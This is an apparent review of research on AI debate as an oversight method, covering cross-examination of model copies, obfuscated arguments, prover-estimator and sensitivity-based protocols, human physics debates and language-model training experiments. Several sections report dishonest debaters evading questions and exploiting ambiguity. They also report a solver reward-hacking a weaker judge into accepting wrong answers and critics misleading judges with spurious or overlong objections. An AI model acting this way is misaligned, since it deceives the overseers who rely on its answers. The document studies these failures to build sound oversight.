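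This protocol needs only the judge's right to read selectively, and it never questions a copy. The debaters do use copies when people's judgements vary. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice estimates that three people in four would find such a flaw in a particular study. The debaters then need a random draw that neither can rig, so each asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the computation continues as if a person had found a flaw. If Bob thinks the estimate is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people.

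Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every oracle probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The judge then needs on the order of *K*² questions. In the worst case *K* is as large as *T*, and the judge would do better to check every step. The method saves questions only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

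The theorems cover problems that a person could settle by reading a complete argument of polynomial length. These include problems in NP and MA, with human judgement as the oracle, if the debaters already have the solution to be checked. Cross-examination saves the judge time here, but it does not extend debate to problems beyond MA.

The same holds for the copy-free kind of cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove there that the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for *s* logic gates, which gives the 23 bits for a million gates. This bound can't be improved much, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂(*n*) bits, and tossing coins saves at most about three. But the honest debater still has to write out all *s* gates. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power,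 and leaves open whether so few bits are enough when that power is limited.

### Arguments too long to write out

*T* is the number of steps in an argument that a person can follow, and that argument may be far longer than the model's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned shortcuts. If the model solves a problem in a million steps, and each step takes a million more to explain to a person, the full explanation has a trillion steps. Alice could instead write out her own million steps, let Bob pick one, and explain only that one, for two million steps in all. But Bob has to know which step to pick, and he doesn't know this if the steps are claims about the factors of RSA-2048.

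The post suggests using fresh copies in a new way, to test whether Alice can know what she claims to know. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a copy of Alice in which ranges the factors lie. Because he knows the answer, he can expose a copy that says there are no factors. The method works only if Bob can create questions with a hidden answer and Alice cannot tell them from real ones. This is possible for factoring, but not for every hard problem. In some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input unpredictably, creating a solved example is as hard as solving a given one.

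A commenter asked why the copy could not just answer "I don't know". That answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question were known to be about as hard as the real one. According to the reply, nobody knew how to state this condition in a useful form.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removes the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. A person judges the last sub-claim. In each round, Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's estimate for a claim differs from what his estimates for its sub-claims imply, and on whether she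 correctly predicted the direction of the difference.

Suppose Alice has split the search for a factor into ten ranges, and neither debater knows which one contains it. Bob gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true claim, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that range into ten again, his next estimates are off by about 0.01. So Alice gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot locate.

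Bob could also abuse this freedom by giving low probabilities to sound arguments. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that, for chosen values ε and ρ, changing the probability of every sub-claim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, the conclusion's probability must change by less than 5 percentage points. If Bob rates each of 11 true sub-claims at 91%, the probability of a conclusion that needs all of them falls to about 35%, while that of a conclusion that needs only a majority stays above 99.9%.

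An honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's can win against her on average, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. If the protocol errs on an unstable argument, it is therefore more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. Rewards also grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an inconsistency gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

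Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by supporting each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, the vote may give a false answer. The independence assumption therefore affects safety.

The proof of the efficiency claim constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him. The bound on his size grows as 4 to the power of the number of sub-claims in each step. That number doesn't grow with the length of the problem, but it can be large. The theorem guarantees correct answers to more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions, or 96% if ε is 0.01. With that value, its bounds suggest hundreds of sub-claims per step (depending on constants the theorem doesn't specify),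 which would make the bound on Bob's size astronomical.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then honest debaters lose too. In her view, the new protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. She was more hopeful about finding that such arguments are rare in practice, or about a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one.

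### How sensitive an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol and stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one at random for the next round.

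In one example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice names 66 as correct and supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false, and Bob has just over a 1/4 chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she names only 50, one false statement is enough to mislead, and Bob's chance of picking it may be only 1/50.

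Fractional block sensitivity extends this count to any rule for combining sub-claims. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, written ρ (a different quantity from the ρ above), is the smallest sum of weights that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is about 3.9. With 50 papers, the sum is 50. If Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights, he hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

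A debate of *d* rounds exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the limit on the sensitivity. With 99 sub-claims per step, three rounds and ρ = 4, a complete check would take 970,299 human judgements. One debate would expose a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 debates, each with one human judgement, would expose it with 99% probability.

In the new protocol, Bob only needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her statements are false. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's, so the guarantee assumes that she commits to a strategy first. The new protocol doesn't require this order, and avoids the cycle that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues feared.

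Alice's argument that RSA-2048 is prime fails immediately under these rules, because one false range would overturn it. But a correct argument also fails if it depends on every one of many steps, such as an argument about a long contract in which every passage matters. An honest Alice must also predict the human judgements very accurately. If she got 1% of them wrong, she would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time.

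Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do much better. If each final sub-claim requires a different oracle question, even a checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, counting Bob's as well as the judge's. In the example with a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, 99% reliability takes at least 63 questions. For arguments of this form, the proof confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that only short or robust arguments can be trusted. Doing better would require either some knowledge of how human judgement works internally or a way for Bob to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

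## What experiments with people and models have shown

### Physics debates between people

In the first tests of cross-examination, people stood in for the AI systems. In 2019 Barnes and colleagues had two debaters who understood a physics question argue before a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a wrong answer using any trick that worked. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of conceptual puzzles that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes with the debate.

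In the early, loosely structured debates, even able and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not do this reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore divided debates into rounds, in which both debaters made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then raised objections in another 250. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose one disputed objection as the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round.

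These limits made it hard to be precise. One debate was about what happens when air escapes from a large bubble in an iceberg floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases and the tub overflows.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms. It floats by pushing aside 900 litres of water, which weigh the same. While the bubble is there, the ice might push aside 700 of those litres and the trapped air 200. Once the air has gone, the ice sinks until it pushes aside all 900 litres itself. The ice now displaces 200 litres more than before, but the total is the same, so nothing spills.

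If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest one can claim to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that water must spill, the dishonest one can claim to have meant the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining this switch did not work reliably in so few characters.

With cross-examination, the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater quotes this and points out that the total does not have to increase. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater points out that the air escapes and does not sink. Barnes and colleagues hoped that if the copy rejected both readings, the honest debater could rephrase the question and,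 if necessary, quote the replies as evidence of evasion.

### Substitutes for copying people

Nobody can copy a person in the middle of a debate, so the team devised two substitutes. The first was good-faith backtracking. If a debater gives an answer the questioner did not expect, the debate returns to the round the question was about. The debater confirms the answer, and the questioner can make different moves from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use.

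This matches the theory's assumption that each debater knows what the other's copies would answer. But it depends on the debaters cooperating, because one who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back. Debates under this rule can show whether commitments help an honest debater, but not whether a dishonest AI system would find a way around them.

The second substitute uses two teams of two. The researchers had not tested it when they published the first write-up. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning to suit the later debate, he can challenge her answer. Alice's partner then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, along with notes that the judge cannot see, and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from Alice's partner. If the guess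 is right, Bob's team wins.

Commenters on the write-up found several flaws in these rules:

- The rules did not cover identical answers or wrong guesses.
- Even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should always challenge, because a blind guess is right half the time.
- A challenge lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, so a team might make one just to share information.
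- If the rules allow only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it up early.

One commenter suggested using yes-or-no questions, with Bob winning outright if Alice and her partner disagree. Bob could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest partners might disagree, while dishonest partners could agree to answer "yes" to everything. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a version without the guess, in which the partner takes over and answers the questions. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

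Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but neither they nor Barnes and Christiano gave accuracy figures for debates with or without it. The human experiments therefore do not show how much cross-examination improves a judge's accuracy, though the iceberg debate shows how a dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody could find

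In one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where water flows faster. She was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Cross-examination could not have helped her, because she already knew everything her opponent knew.

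By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. They published three, about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree in which the answer to the main question depends on answers to smaller questions, which depend on others in turn. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to check every node.

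Honest arguments turned out to be large as well. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees to compare, and each already had about 30 nodes with less than half of it worked out. The largest disagreement at an end point was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Such small differences matter in a long argument. A conclusion that needs 30 independent steps holds with probability 74% if each step is 99% likely, but only 29% if each is 96% likely.

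A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest trees. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, so the evidence consists of examples from a small group of people.

### Separated language models

Language models, unlike people, are easy to copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as questioning the opponent after erasing its memory of the debate. No published experiment appears to have compared this with ordinary debate using the same models, questions and judge.

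Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) ran the closest test of separated provers in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. They used 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution and one in which a model had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug changed seven characters. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as verifier and had to accept or reject each solution after questioning one or two copies of a stronger model, GPT-4o. All the models went through eight rounds of training on exchanges that had earned them a reward.

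Questioning either one prover or two separated provers raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over that of a verifier trained alone. The second prover made more difference in the worst cases. When Hammond and Adam-Day ran the verifier ten times on each solution, the share of solutions it got wrong every time was lowest with two separated provers.

Debate did less well at first because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest this happened because one debater needs to point to only one bug, while the other has to defend every line. Training made the problem worse, since the verifier learned only from cases it had judged correctly. When they replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, debate improved and did particularly well on the worst cases.

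These results do not isolate the effect of separation, because the two separated provers argue for the same verdict while the debaters argue for opposite ones. In the sample transcripts, the verifier also never asks both provers the same question, so it does not directly check that their answers agree. The proof of MIP = NEXP depends on such a check. On a simpler task, telling whether two small networks are the same, verifiers learned to do well with one prover but did not improve with two. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the task has a simple method that needs only one prover and is harder to learn with more.

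In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge cannot see, and neither copy sees the other's argument. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge who saw no arguments. Nobody cross-examined an earlier copy of either debater, so the results do not show whether an opponent could have exposed contradictions this way.

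### Questions and critics in ordinary debate

Tests of ordinary debate give some indirect evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and in debates a critic said whether it agreed and why. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them.

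Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect either. Neither result is much evidence about cross-examination, because the speakers who answered could remember the whole debate. The tasks also left little room for ambiguity, since the judge could see the exact program or grid under dispute. In the physics debates, problems arose when a concept took too long to explain.

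*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, proposes cross-examination as practiced in American policy debate, where speakers answer an opponent's questions after each opening speech. These speakers also know what has been said so far and can adapt their answers to it. The post reports no experiments. Its author later came across the 2020 write-ups and suggested revisiting that work with current models.

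In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models train on a judge's verdicts. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, its accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

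This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Cross-examination might give a critic another way to mislead the judge, by quoting only the most damaging of several answers.

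*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people corrected mistaken judgements after debates, while weaker AI judges did not. Experiments with AI judges may therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

### What a developer would have to establish

In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for debate, a structured argument that a system trained through debate would be safe to use. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument requires debate to provide a reward signal that developers can trust. It also rests on assumptions about convergence (whether training settles on good play), exploration (whether the models try enough strategies) and obfuscated arguments.

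For mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues' results support the first requirement, as long as the critic's word limit holds. Convergence looks less certain. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

A developer who wanted to use cross-examination would also have to test whether copies of an honest model rarely contradict one another, even when an opponent picks the questions and can repeat them, and whether the opponent can predict the copies' answers well enough to know which step to attack. The developer would then have to check whether training converges, since the game may have no equilibrium. To test cross-examination directly, the developer could run the same debates twice, sending the questions to an opponent who remembers the whole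 debate in one run and to a copy that does not in the other, and compare how often the judge is right.
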